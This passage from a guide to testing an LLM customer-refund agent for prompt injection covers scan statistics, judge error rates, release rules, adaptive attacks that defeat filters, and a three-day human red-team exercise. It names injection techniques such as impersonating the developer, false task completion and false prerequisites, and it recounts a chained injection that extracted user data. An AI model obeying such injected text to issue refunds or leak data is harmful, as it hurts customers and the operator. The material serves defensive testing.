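The team therefore needs 299 attempts, which is why the nightly scan has 300. Twenty attempts would reveal the weakness only 18% of the time. At a success rate of 0.5%, the lowest in the competition described earlier, the team would need 598 attempts, and at 0.1% it would need almost 3,000.

The same calculation shows that a short clean scan proves little. If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 3%, because a 2.95% rate would produce that result one time in twenty (1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295). Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this upper limit, which is about 1% after 300 straight failed attempts and about 0.3% after 1,000.

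Real attempts are rarely independent. Running each of thirty prompts ten times shows how the agent responds to those thirty wordings, but not to others. If an attack works only in Portuguese, repeating English prompts won't reveal it. OWASP suggests varying each attack by swapping in synonyms, encoding the text or changing its format. With a fixed number of attempts, testing more wordings with fewer repeats will usually find more weaknesses, while more repeats measure each weakness more precisely.

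Averages can hide the weaknesses an attacker would use. In a scan of thirty prompts, one prompt might succeed in five of its ten attempts while the others always fail. The overall success rate is 1.7%, but anyone who finds the successful prompt has an even chance of success each time they use it. To show such weaknesses, garak reports "hit@k", the share of prompts that succeed at least once in *k* attempts. If each of five prompts succeeds once in five attempts, the average rate is 20% and hit@5 is 100%. For the refund agent, hit@k is more useful because an attacker can keep sending emails.

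### How often judges are wrong

These calculations assume that the judge is always right. Brokman and colleagues tested that assumption in 2024 with garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval. They ran about 5,000 attack prompts against four models and labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand. In the worst case, a scanner misjudged 37% of the successful attacks.

The 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks applies only to garak and comes from its largest "margin of error", 26%, on one category of attacks against one model. Brokman and colleagues equate the two figures without explaining the conversion. For jailbreaks, garak's margin ranged from 11% to 17%. The study also left out replies with ambiguous outcomes, so the judges may do worse in everyday use.

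The errors had simple causes. One rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a reply in which the model said it would write unethical content. Another missed a successful jailbreak because it required a colon after a name. A language-model judge identified harmful advice but still passed the reply because it also contained a refusal.

Developers have since started to measure how accurate their judges are. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) recounts that PyRIT's first judges searched for words such as "Sorry". Microsoft replaced them with language models but knew about the new judges' mistakes only from experience, so it had people label several hundred replies to compare with the judges' results. *Detector Quality Metrics* now grades garak's judges too, using labels from both people and language models. When garak calculates the uncertainty around a success rate, it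 allows for the known errors of graded judges but treats those that still have no grade as if they made no errors.

Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* gives results for several PyRIT judges. Recall is the share of real successes that a judge finds, and precision is the share of its reported successes that are real. The judge with the best balance of recall and precision counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a success. It had 96% recall and 76% precision. Two other judges answer a true-or-false question about the reply. One had 70% recall and 89% precision, and the other had 55% recall and 87% precision.

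All three use GPT-4o, which is now old, so a newer model may do better. The human labels cover subjects such as violence, hate speech and privacy, and a judge could perform quite differently on refund emails. The figures also can't be compared directly with the 2024 ones because the replies and tools differ. A team can now look up or measure a judge's errors, which is a clear improvement, but those errors can still be large. A judge with 55% recall, for example, misses 45% of successful attacks.

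Suppose a team runs 1,000 attacks and 100 succeed, but the judge misses 37% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the failures. It finds 63 real successes and adds 45 false ones (5% of 900), so it reports 108. That total is close to the true count, but the report omits 37 successful attacks.

Microsoft's published figures imply that its best-balanced judge wrongly flagged about 28% of failed attacks, and that the 70%-recall judge flagged about 8%. If those rates carried over to the same 1,000 attacks, the reports would look like this:

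| Judge | Successes reported | Real | False | Real successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 108 | 63 | 45 | 37 |
| PyRIT, 96% recall | 352 | 96 | 256 | 4 |
| PyRIT, 70% recall | 145 | 70 | 75 | 30 |

The judge with 96% recall produces the least accurate total because most of the attacks failed, and the judge can mistake any failed attack for a success. Its precision was 76% on Microsoft's test set because about half the replies there were real successes, but it would be only 27% here. A good score on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to the number of false alarms in a scan where attacks rarely work.

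If the team knows both error rates, it can correct the total:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

For the invented judge, this gives (0.108 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.37 − 0.05) = 0.10, which is the true rate. The correction doesn't show which 37 successful attacks the judge missed, and the team needs those to fix the weaknesses behind them. Misses also make scans less sensitive. If a weakness has a 1% success rate, the team needs about 475 attempts with this judge for a 95% chance of a genuine detection, compared with 299 if the judge missed nothing.

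The refund log shows whether the agent's most serious failure occurred, so that check doesn't need a language model. For failures that only appear in the wording of a reply, the engineer should read every attack that the judge marked successful and a random sample of the rest. In the invented example, 37 of the 892 attacks that the judge marked unsuccessful had actually succeeded, so a random sample of 50 would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

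A team can also have several judges grade the same replies, then read the ones they disagree on. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes a built-in measure of this agreement in Inspect, the institute's open-source testing framework. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, though, because judges built on similar models may make the same mistake.

### Rules for blocking a release

A release rule determines which scan results block a change. A rule that blocks a change whenever any attack succeeds will often block harmless changes. Suppose each of the twenty attacks in the short set has a 1% success rate. At least one will succeed in 18% of runs, even if the engineer has only corrected a spelling mistake. If the judge has a 5% false-alarm rate, 64% of runs would contain at least one false alarm even if every attack failed.

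When a check fails only some of the time, engineers learn to press "run again" until it passes. This habit is often harmless in ordinary software testing, where a test can fail at random even though the product works. In a security check, however, a random failure may mean that the attack really did obtain a refund, so the engineer should read the log before rerunning the check. If the attack did succeed, repeating it 50 times will show whether it works often or rarely, but it belongs on the list of weaknesses either way.

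Deadlines can also push a team to loosen its limits. A team might set a limit of 2% on the attack success rate, measure 2.7% the day before a launch, and raise the limit to 3%. The change is easy to defend because the measurement is uncertain. Eight successes in 300 attempts (2.7%) are compatible with a true rate from about 1.2% to 5.2%. But if the team uses that uncertainty only to let releases through, the limit no longer serves its purpose. The team should choose the limit and the number of attempts before it sees the result.

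Comparisons with other products can also make a poor result look acceptable. Garak compares a target's results with those of a selection of recent models. According to garak's *Calibration*, a target can perform badly and still score well on this comparison if the other models also performed badly. The comparison can help the team choose a model, but customers lose the same amount of money even if a competitor's agent would have made the same mistake.

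A scan of the bare model is the most misleading test. It is easy to set up because the engineer only has to enter the model's name and an access key, but it leaves out the team's instructions, filters, document store and tools. It may report jailbreaks that the product's filter would have stopped. It also can't find an unauthorised refund, because the bare model has no refund tool, so a team could pass the scan before every release without ever testing the attack it fears most.

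A workable rule for the example team would have four parts:

- The scan runs against a copy of the complete product and evaluates at least 1,000 replies.
- No attack causes a refund or reveals another customer's data, according to the logs.
- Less serious failures stay below a limit that the team wrote down beforehand.
- Anyone who grants an exception records their name, the reason and the date on which it ends.

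The second part of the rule is strict, and the agent may not be able to meet it. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, a scan of 1,000 independent attempts has a 99% chance of finding at least one success. If the agent can't meet the rule, the team should keep the rule and reduce what the refund tool can do without approval. Even after a clean scan, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%, so a clean scan can't justify letting the agent issue unlimited refunds.

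### The weekly hour

The example team sets aside one hour a week, or 46 hours a year, to keep the checks working. The engineer uses it to read attacks reported as successful, repair tests that a product change has broken, and check a few of the judge's decisions by hand. The hour doesn't include adding new attacks or building the suite, which takes extra time in the first year.

Whether an hour is enough depends mainly on how many false alarms the judge raises. Seven nightly scans make 2,100 attempts a week. A judge that wrongly marks 5% of them as failures would raise about 105 false alarms, which would take an hour and three quarters to read at a minute each. Rules based on the refund log should produce far fewer. A team that wants a language model to judge the other replies can run that part once a week, which cuts the false alarms to about 15.

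The checks and the 187 hours for notices and patches take up 233 of the team's 368 hours, leaving 135 for new attacks, red-teaming by hand and everything else.

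## Keeping the tests current as attacks and models change

Suppose the example team's nightly scan hasn't recorded a successful attack for six months. The product may have become safer, or attackers may have moved on to methods that the thirty test attacks don't cover. The scan results would be the same either way. To find out which, the team has to keep adding attacks that might work and repeat its tests whenever the model changes.

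### How a test stops being informative

A test attack is useful only while it has some chance of succeeding. OpenAI trains an internal model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections. An early version discovered a technique named "Fake Chain-of-Thought" that fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train later models, and the technique fools GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. A team that moved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol would see this test start to pass and could conclude that the new model resists this technique, but not that it resists others.

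Whole collections of attacks age in the same way. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) says that the fixed attacks in early public tests had stopped working on leading new models by mid-2025. The best known of these tests is AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an agent reads data that an attacker has tampered with.

A perfect score against a standard attack can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran AgentDojo's standard attack against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, and it never succeeded. They then used a program that rewrote the attack after each failure, and it succeeded in 75% of the scenarios. A team that had put a filter in front of GPT-5 Mini and run only the standard attack would have measured a 0% success rate and might have credited the filter, even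 though the rate was also 0% without it.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some defences add instructions to the prompt, some retrain the model on known attacks, and some filter its inputs or outputs. Others rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually from static tests.

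The researchers used four kinds of adaptive attack. Each one proposes a text, scores the result, keeps the best attempts and revises them:

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to work out which pieces of text to change. They need access to the weights, and the researchers still consider them unreliable.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for attempts that come closer to success.
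- Search attacks have an LLM rewrite earlier attempts, using the target's replies as feedback, for up to 800 attempts per scenario.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers chose the attacks they expected to work best against each of the 12 defences. Against most of the defences, these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against one retrained model, MetaSecAlign, and a search attack raised the rate to 96%.

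The filter results matter most to a small team because a filter is the easiest defence to add. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the search attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The table rounds two of these rates to 90%.

| Filter | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
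|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

PIGuard gave the most protection, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. A support agent with that drop would leave many customers unanswered. The results also depend on the model behind the filter. Model Armor made little difference on Gemini 2.5 Pro but cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 56%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger attack budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

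On the 29 scenarios where the researchers could compare the search program with people, the program succeeded in 69% and the human attackers together succeeded in all 29. Much of that advantage came from having many people try. Three people attempted every scenario. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two. The program also ran only once on each scenario.

### How strong an attacker to expect

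Nasr and colleagues assume a very strong attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. In the filter tests, the search program also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. They chose this attacker to find out whether a defence can be broken at all, and left open how much effort that takes.

A small team also needs to know how much effort an attack takes. Against the four filters, the median successful search took between 21 and 93 attempts, depending on the filter and model. A stranger who emails the refund agent would probably need more, because they can't see the filter's score or the tool calls, only whether a reply or a refund arrives. Dozens of odd emails from one sender might also attract attention.

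Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters because they can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. The example team can reasonably use a filter if it lets ordinary customer emails through. But the team shouldn't give the agent more freedom to issue refunds just because the filter passed a static test.

The researchers noticed no completely new technique among the search program's attacks. The program tried different encodings, languages, formats and disguises that were already public, and kept adjusting them until something worked. This makes the work more manageable for small teams like the example team, which can do a modest version of the same search with known techniques.

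### What later studies found

Earlier work had already found a gap between static and adaptive results. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an early 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defences more than half the time. A later comparison, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), found a smaller gap. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the strongest static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The gap evidently depends on the model, the defences and the attacker, so the 90% figure doesn't apply generally.

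*AutoDojo* (2026) describes a test that generates new injections for each defence. PIGuard again reduced the fixed attack's success rate to 0% on every model, but the new injections succeeded against most defences that had stopped the fixed attack. As in the 2025 results, the most protective defences also tended to reduce usefulness the most.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while application code that checked replies before delivery leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. This result applies less well to failures such as misleading promises, which are harder for code to detect than a known secret.

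Automated attackers have also improved. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of a set of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human attackers succeeded on only a small share. That reverses the 2025 comparison, although the two tests used different models and scenarios. Kurakin and colleagues used a swarm of agents that share notes and study one another's best attempts. The swarm could reliably mislead models that had looked robust in public tests, and every target became less resistant as the attacker grew more capable. The attacks tried to trigger harmless, irrelevant tool calls, and the researchers switched off Gemini's external protections. The results therefore show how well the models themselves ignore injected instructions, and a complete product might do better.

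A small team can't simply download an attacker of this quality. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, and Kurakin and colleagues write that most researchers withhold their code or attacking models for fear of misuse. They call Siren, from Meta's researchers, the only reproducible open-source option, and found that it rarely succeeded even against older models. Others have run released code for similar programs, but that doesn't guarantee a useful test. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence, reports that one such program, PISmith, scored zero against most of the set-ups tested and so never learned which attempts were better. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness.

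The example team should be equally careful if an automated attacker finds nothing. It can run the attacker against a test copy of the product with the filter and protective instructions removed. If the attacker fails there too, its failure against the full product is no evidence that the defences work.

### More attacks, but few techniques

Automated attackers can produce thousands of successful attacks, which a team could use to refresh an old test suite. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection of attacks gives better protection.

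Researchers ran two attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 training tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods new to both. At worst, these attacks hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 test tasks, and the other copy in 11.

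He and colleagues attribute the difference partly to repetition. Once a program finds a technique that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns more reward by reusing that technique on the next task. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety by measuring differences in the text, but RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words. Training a model on the results exposes it to thousands of rewordings of a few techniques and leaves it vulnerable to the rest.

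To check this explanation, the researchers used an LLM to describe how each successful attack diverted the agent, and grouped similar descriptions. They measured how well the groups explained attacks from outside the collection, on a scale from 0 to 1. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's score stopped improving early in the run.

Their own program, PIPETTE, earns extra reward for a successful attack that uses a new technique. Its score reached about 0.60. It collected the most attacks, 8,299, and when a model was trained on them in the same way, attacks succeeded against it in at most 8 of the 40 tasks. A large collection is therefore not harmful in itself and can be very useful if it contains many techniques.

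The evidence is limited. If the two groups of 40 were independent samples, chance alone would produce a difference as large as 19 against 11 about one time in ten. When the researchers repeated the comparison with another model or training method, the larger collection did worse in two settings and better in one, each time by only one or two tasks. The models were small, and nobody checked the LLM's technique scores against human judgement. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, explains that simple attacks had already succeeded on all of them against the unprotected model.

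Still, the explanation is plausible, and the failure of retrained models in the replication on Qwen3-4B and Llama was also attributed to narrow coverage of techniques. Another result from He and colleagues supports adaptive tests more directly. They compared their full defence, PIPETTE, with SecOPD on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. Fixed attacks succeeded about 0.5% of the time against both, so a static test couldn't separate them. An adaptive search then hijacked the SecOPD model in 12 of the 40 hard tasks and the PIPETTE model in 2.

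### Counting techniques instead of prompts

Teams should record how many techniques the attacks in their test suite cover. Two attacks use the same technique if they give the model the same reason to abandon its task. For example, an English email and a Portuguese email that both pose as orders from the developer use the same technique with different wording. Varying the wording helps, but it doesn't make up for missing techniques.

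Some techniques are simple to describe without giving usable text. Zico Kolter, co-founder of the security company Gray Swan, warns of another in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*: long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions. The example team could start its list with these five:

| Technique | What the model is led to believe | Described by |
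|---|---|---|
| False prerequisite | It must take the attacker's action before it can help the customer | Nasr and colleagues |
| Impersonation | The text comes from the developer or the system | Nasr and colleagues |
| False completion | The customer's request is finished and a new task has begun | He and colleagues |
| Disguised task item | The action already belongs to the current workflow | He and colleagues |
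| Code-like passage | A long technical text contains genuine instructions | iAfrica |

Suppose the engineer sorts the 30 nightly attacks by technique and finds that 18 use impersonation, 9 use a false prerequisite and 3 use false completion. The suite tests only three techniques. Ten techniques with three wordings each would need the same 300 attempts and cover a much wider range of attacks.

The scan should also report a success rate for each attack technique. Cisco, which sells security products, recommends this after testing 15 models and finding that they differed widely in their resistance to the same technique, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

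### When the model changes

Providers of hosted models usually offer dated versions that stay fixed, along with a general name that points to the latest version. The example team should use a dated version so that it can choose when to switch. It will still have to switch eventually, because providers retire old versions. The engineer should put the announced retirement date in the calendar and test the replacement while both versions are available.

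Newer models are often more resistant to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The success rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been 99%, so repetition seems to help real attackers less than that calculation predicts, though it still helps them a great deal.

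Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, which reports the model's test results, gives much lower attack success rates. In a general Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios that tested Opus 5 as a browser agent.

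Three details affect how a customer should read that last result:

- It applies only with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's own products that scans incoming data and blocks dangerous actions. Without it, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time. A team that builds its own agent should start from that figure.
- Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 without Auto Mode, at 0.93%, so the newest or largest model isn't always the safest choice.
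- Zero successes in 129 independent trials would still be compatible with a true rate of about 2.3%.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but it trained the model with attacks from GPT-Red. The result shows that the training worked against this attacker, and another attacker might succeed more often.

Independent tests show that resistance to attacks depends heavily on the choice of model. In Gray Swan's public tracker, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A team that switched to a cheaper model with downloadable weights could quickly lose years of progress in resisting attacks.

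Models also differ in their particular weaknesses. The non-profit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly known jailbreak techniques and tried 1,500 combinations on each of four models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests covered weapons and hacking, so they don't predict how often a model would grant a false refund. But they do show that one model's resistance to a set of attacks is weak evidence that the next model will resist them.

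Defences don't carry over reliably from one model to another either. Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting, which marks parts of the prompt to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted. On GPT-5 Mini, it cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate fell only from 100% to 99%. On Llama-3.3 70B, it gave almost no protection, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57% to 39%. A team that kept this defence after switching models could lose much of the protection or end up with a less useful agent.

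Changing a model's settings can matter as much as moving to a new version. In Cisco's tests, multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88.3% of the time with reasoning mode off and 43.5% with it on. The researchers found no such difference in any public benchmark or model description they reviewed, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The team should therefore record the model's settings with each result and treat any change to them as a model change.

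For each change, the engineer runs the full release suite on the old and new versions with the same instructions, filters and tools. The run should include attacks the team has retired from the nightly scan, since a weakness can return.

Cisco suggests holding back a model for review if the success rate of the most successful types of attack rises by more than three percentage points. That is a sensible starting point for less serious failures, but the team needs enough attempts to apply it. If attacks on the old and new versions had the same true success rate of 5%, and the team made 300 independent attempts on each, chance would produce a rise of at least three points about one time in twenty. With 1,000 attempts on each, this would happen only about one time in a thousand.

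### Where new techniques appear

No single source is both fast and easy to use. The delays in this comparison are estimates based on how each source works:

| Source | Delay | Use to a small team |
|---|---|---|
| Research preprints | Shortest for techniques that researchers discover | Detailed methods, sometimes with code, but too many papers to read and often tests on small models |
| Provider notices and system cards | Often after the provider has trained a newer model to resist the technique | Retirement dates and success rates for the model in use, but few details to reproduce |
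| New scanner versions | Until a maintainer writes the test | Ready to run, but not adapted to the product |
| MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems | Until MITRE reviews and adds the technique | Standard names and case studies, good for finding gaps in a suite |
| OWASP's list of LLM risks | A year or more between editions | Broad categories for planning, too general for writing a test |

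Preprints are the best source of new tests, as long as the team reads very few of them. Nasr and colleagues released their preprint in October 2025, but the USENIX Security conference didn't publish the paper until 2026, so a team that waited for formal publication would have lost months.

Provider notices can arrive late for customers on older models. By the time the public learned about GPT-Red in July 2026, OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train every release since GPT-5.3. Anyone still using GPT-5.1 had been vulnerable to the same techniques that whole time. The team still needs to read these notices because no other source gives retirement dates.

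OWASP's list changes too slowly to supply new attacks. Prompt injection kept first place in 2026, although the techniques had changed. The example team can check the list once a year, and ATLAS every few months, to see whether its suite misses a whole category.

### A monthly routine

At the start of each month, the engineer skims a few preprints, the provider's notices and the release notes of the team's scanners, then picks two techniques that fit the product. Each has to reach the agent through an email or a stored document and differ from the techniques already in the suite. It also has to cause real harm if it succeeds, such as a refund or a leak of customer data. The example team uses a hosted model, so the engineer rules out attacks that need access to the model's weights. Attacks that build up over several messages qualify, since a customer can keep replying to the agent.

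The engineer then writes several versions of each technique for the refund agent and runs them against the test copy. If an attack fails, the engineer checks the reply, the log and the filter's decision, and revises the attack text. This makes the test adaptive, though far weaker than an attack by a swarm of agents. A scanner with an attacking LLM can continue the search overnight. At five seconds per attempt, 250 attempts take about 21 minutes for each scenario, plus the time the attacking model needs to write them.

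The team should hide some tests from whoever builds the defence. Otherwise, a colleague may adjust the filter until it catches the exact emails in the tests, and the suite will pass without the product becoming much safer. It is better to hide whole techniques than a random selection of prompts, because the visible prompts may be rewordings of the hidden ones. Each month, the engineer can add one of the two new techniques to the nightly scan and the other to a private set that runs before each release.

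On a team of six engineers, one person writes the hidden tests and another adjusts the filter and the agent's instructions. If a hidden attack succeeds, its author has to reveal it so the team can fix the weakness. The attack then moves to the ordinary suite, and a new hidden attack replaces it.

The last monthly task is to retire tests whose attacks can no longer succeed. If that is true of 20 of the 30 nightly attacks, only 100 of the 300 attempts provide new information. A night with no successful attacks would then rule out success rates above about 3% for the remaining attacks, instead of 1% for all 30.

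If an attack runs ten times a night and fails all 900 times over 90 nights, the engineer can run it another 50 times with the filter off. If it then succeeds, it still tests the filter and should stay in the nightly scan. If it still fails, the engineer can remove it from the nightly scan, but the team should keep it to rerun when the model changes.

### The 120 hours

The example team allows four hours for each new technique. This might include half an hour to find and understand it, an hour to write the first versions, an hour and a half to run and revise them, and an hour to record the result and change a permission or filter if needed. Two techniques a month take 96 hours a year (2 × 4 × 12).

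The team also expects three model changes a year at eight hours each, or 24 hours. Most of that time goes into reading successful attacks, comparing the two versions and repairing instructions that the new model interprets differently. The yearly total is 120 hours:

yearly hours = (techniques a month × hours each × 12) + (model changes a year × hours each)

These are assumptions, like the team's other inputs. Three changes a year may be too few for a team that follows every release. Anthropic, for example, went from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 in less than a year, with at least two versions in between. Six changes would take 48 hours and raise the total to 144 hours.

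At two techniques a month, a team would need 30 months to work through a list as long as FAR.AI's, even if nobody published anything new. Many of those techniques won't apply to a refund agent, so choosing the relevant ones saves more time than writing tests faster.

The team has 135 of its 368 hours left after notices, patches and the weekly upkeep of the checks. New techniques and model changes take 120 of those, leaving 15 hours for human red-teaming and everything else.

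## Running human red-team exercises with few people

The nightly scan and the monthly search for new techniques mostly test attacks that someone has already described. In a human red-team exercise, people attack the whole product for several days and decide what to try next based on what they have just seen. The example team plans two exercises a year, each with two people working for three days. The two exercises take 96 hours in total, far more than the 15 hours that remain.

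### What people find that scanners miss

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 products in more than 80 operations. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents eight lessons from this work and describes five cases.

In one operation, the red team chained several weaknesses. It first used prompt injections in a less common language to discover the product's internal Python functions. It then used an indirect injection to produce a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. The team wrote all the injections by hand. A scanner that sends one attack and checks one reply might have recorded the first step as a minor leak and stopped there.

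Another operation found an ordinary software flaw in a video-processing product, which used an old version of FFmpeg, an open-source tool for handling video. An attacker could upload a malicious file that made the server send requests to internal resources, much like the LMDeploy flaw described earlier. The product's developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. Scanning the model's replies can't find this kind of flaw. In the example team's product, the library that opens email attachments is worth checking for similar flaws.

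People can also notice when someone abuses a business rule without an obvious attack. Suppose the refund agent may refund up to 40% of an order without approval. A customer complains politely three times and receives 40% each time, for a total of 120% of the price. A judge that checks calls to the refund tool one by one would approve all three, because each is within the limit.

Ordinary software has the same problem. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Graylog, a log management program. Users with a read-only role could create access tokens for their own accounts. Graylog checked that they could create tokens but not whose account a token was for, so they could also request one for an administrator's account. The program's reply looked the same as for a legitimate request, so a tester had to know who was allowed to do what to recognise the flaw.

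Bullwinkel and colleagues don't compare people with scanners on the same products, so we can't tell from their cases how many flaws a scanner would have missed. Once people have found a flaw, they can usually write an automated test for it.

### How far Microsoft's lessons apply to six engineers

The most useful lesson for a small team is to start from a harm and work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that this makes an exercise more likely to produce results tied to real risks. It also saves time by narrowing the attacks to try, since two people can't try every known attack in three days.

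They also recommend simple attacks. In one case, a model that reads images usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the same instructions appeared in an image. Engineers with no background in machine learning can try attacks like this. However, the operations date from 2024 or earlier, and the best models have since become much harder to mislead. Simple attacks on the model may now fail more often, but an old library for handling attachments is still just as easy to exploit.

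Microsoft moved from fully manual testing to manual testing supported by PyRIT. In its summary of the paper, Microsoft says that red teaming "can't be automated entirely". People still have to set priorities, design attacks on the whole system and judge replies in specialised fields. Microsoft brings in outside experts for subjects such as medicine, but the example team's own staff are the experts on its refund policy.

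The example team's engineers can also look up the names of internal functions, which Microsoft's red team had to discover, so they have more time for attacks.

Microsoft's division of labour is harder to copy. Its red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have separate resources to fix them. In the example team, the same six people do both. Bullwinkel and colleagues also give no figures for hours per operation or findings per hour, so their experience can't confirm that three days is enough.

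### A three-day exercise

The two people should include one who didn't build the refund function. They work on the test copy with the dummy payment system, and a colleague reads the security notices for those three days. This schedule assumes eight-hour days:

| Half-day | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose the harm and write down the business rules | One or two harms and a page of rules |
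| 2 | Map the paths by which untrusted text enters | A list of paths and the tools each can reach |
| 3 and 4 | Attack | Logs of every attempt |
| 5 | Record and repeat the successful attacks | A list of findings in order of harm |
| 6 | Fix what can be fixed, and write tests | Changes, new tests and dates for the rest |

The pair chooses a harm to test for, which might be a stranger obtaining a refund that the policy forbids. They then write the policy as rules that someone could break, including who may receive a refund, for which order, within what time and up to what total. They can derive an attack from each rule. If only the buyer may receive a refund, a tester can ask for one as someone else. If an order qualifies for a refund for 30 days after delivery, a tester can pose as the customer and lie about the delivery date to see whether the agent checks the order record.

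The pair maps the paths by which untrusted text can reach the agent. It can arrive in an email's body, subject line, sender display name, attachments or quoted earlier messages, or in a delivery note that the customer typed at checkout and the agent reads when it looks up the order. For each path, the pair notes who can write the text and which tools the agent can call after reading it. They also decide how many attempts each path will get, because OWASP advises setting the minimum coverage before testing starts.

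One person writes attacks while the other watches the logs, and they swap every hour or two. They begin with plain requests and lies, then try injections, then combine whatever worked. They should also cause failures on purpose. OWASP suggests testing tool errors, half-finished tasks and conversations long enough to fill the model's context window (the maximum text it can process at once). For example, if the payment system times out after issuing a refund, the agent may try again and refund the customer twice.

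For each successful attack, the pair records the exact input, the model version and settings, and the log of tool calls, then repeats the attack ten times. They also list every path they didn't test, because OWASP treats gaps in coverage as findings.

The pair should first fix flaws that are cheap to exploit and costly to the company. Bullwinkel and colleagues say security work aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. They recommend several rounds of attack and repair, since a fix can introduce a new weakness. Three days leave time for only a short second round, in which the pair repeats each successful attack against the repaired product.

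**Each finding should become a test.** The repeated partial refunds become a direct test of the refund function, which should reject any call that takes the total above the limit. The team adds a successful injection to the scanner, along with several rewordings of it. The FFmpeg case would have led to a rule that fails any build containing the old version.

### How small exercises fail

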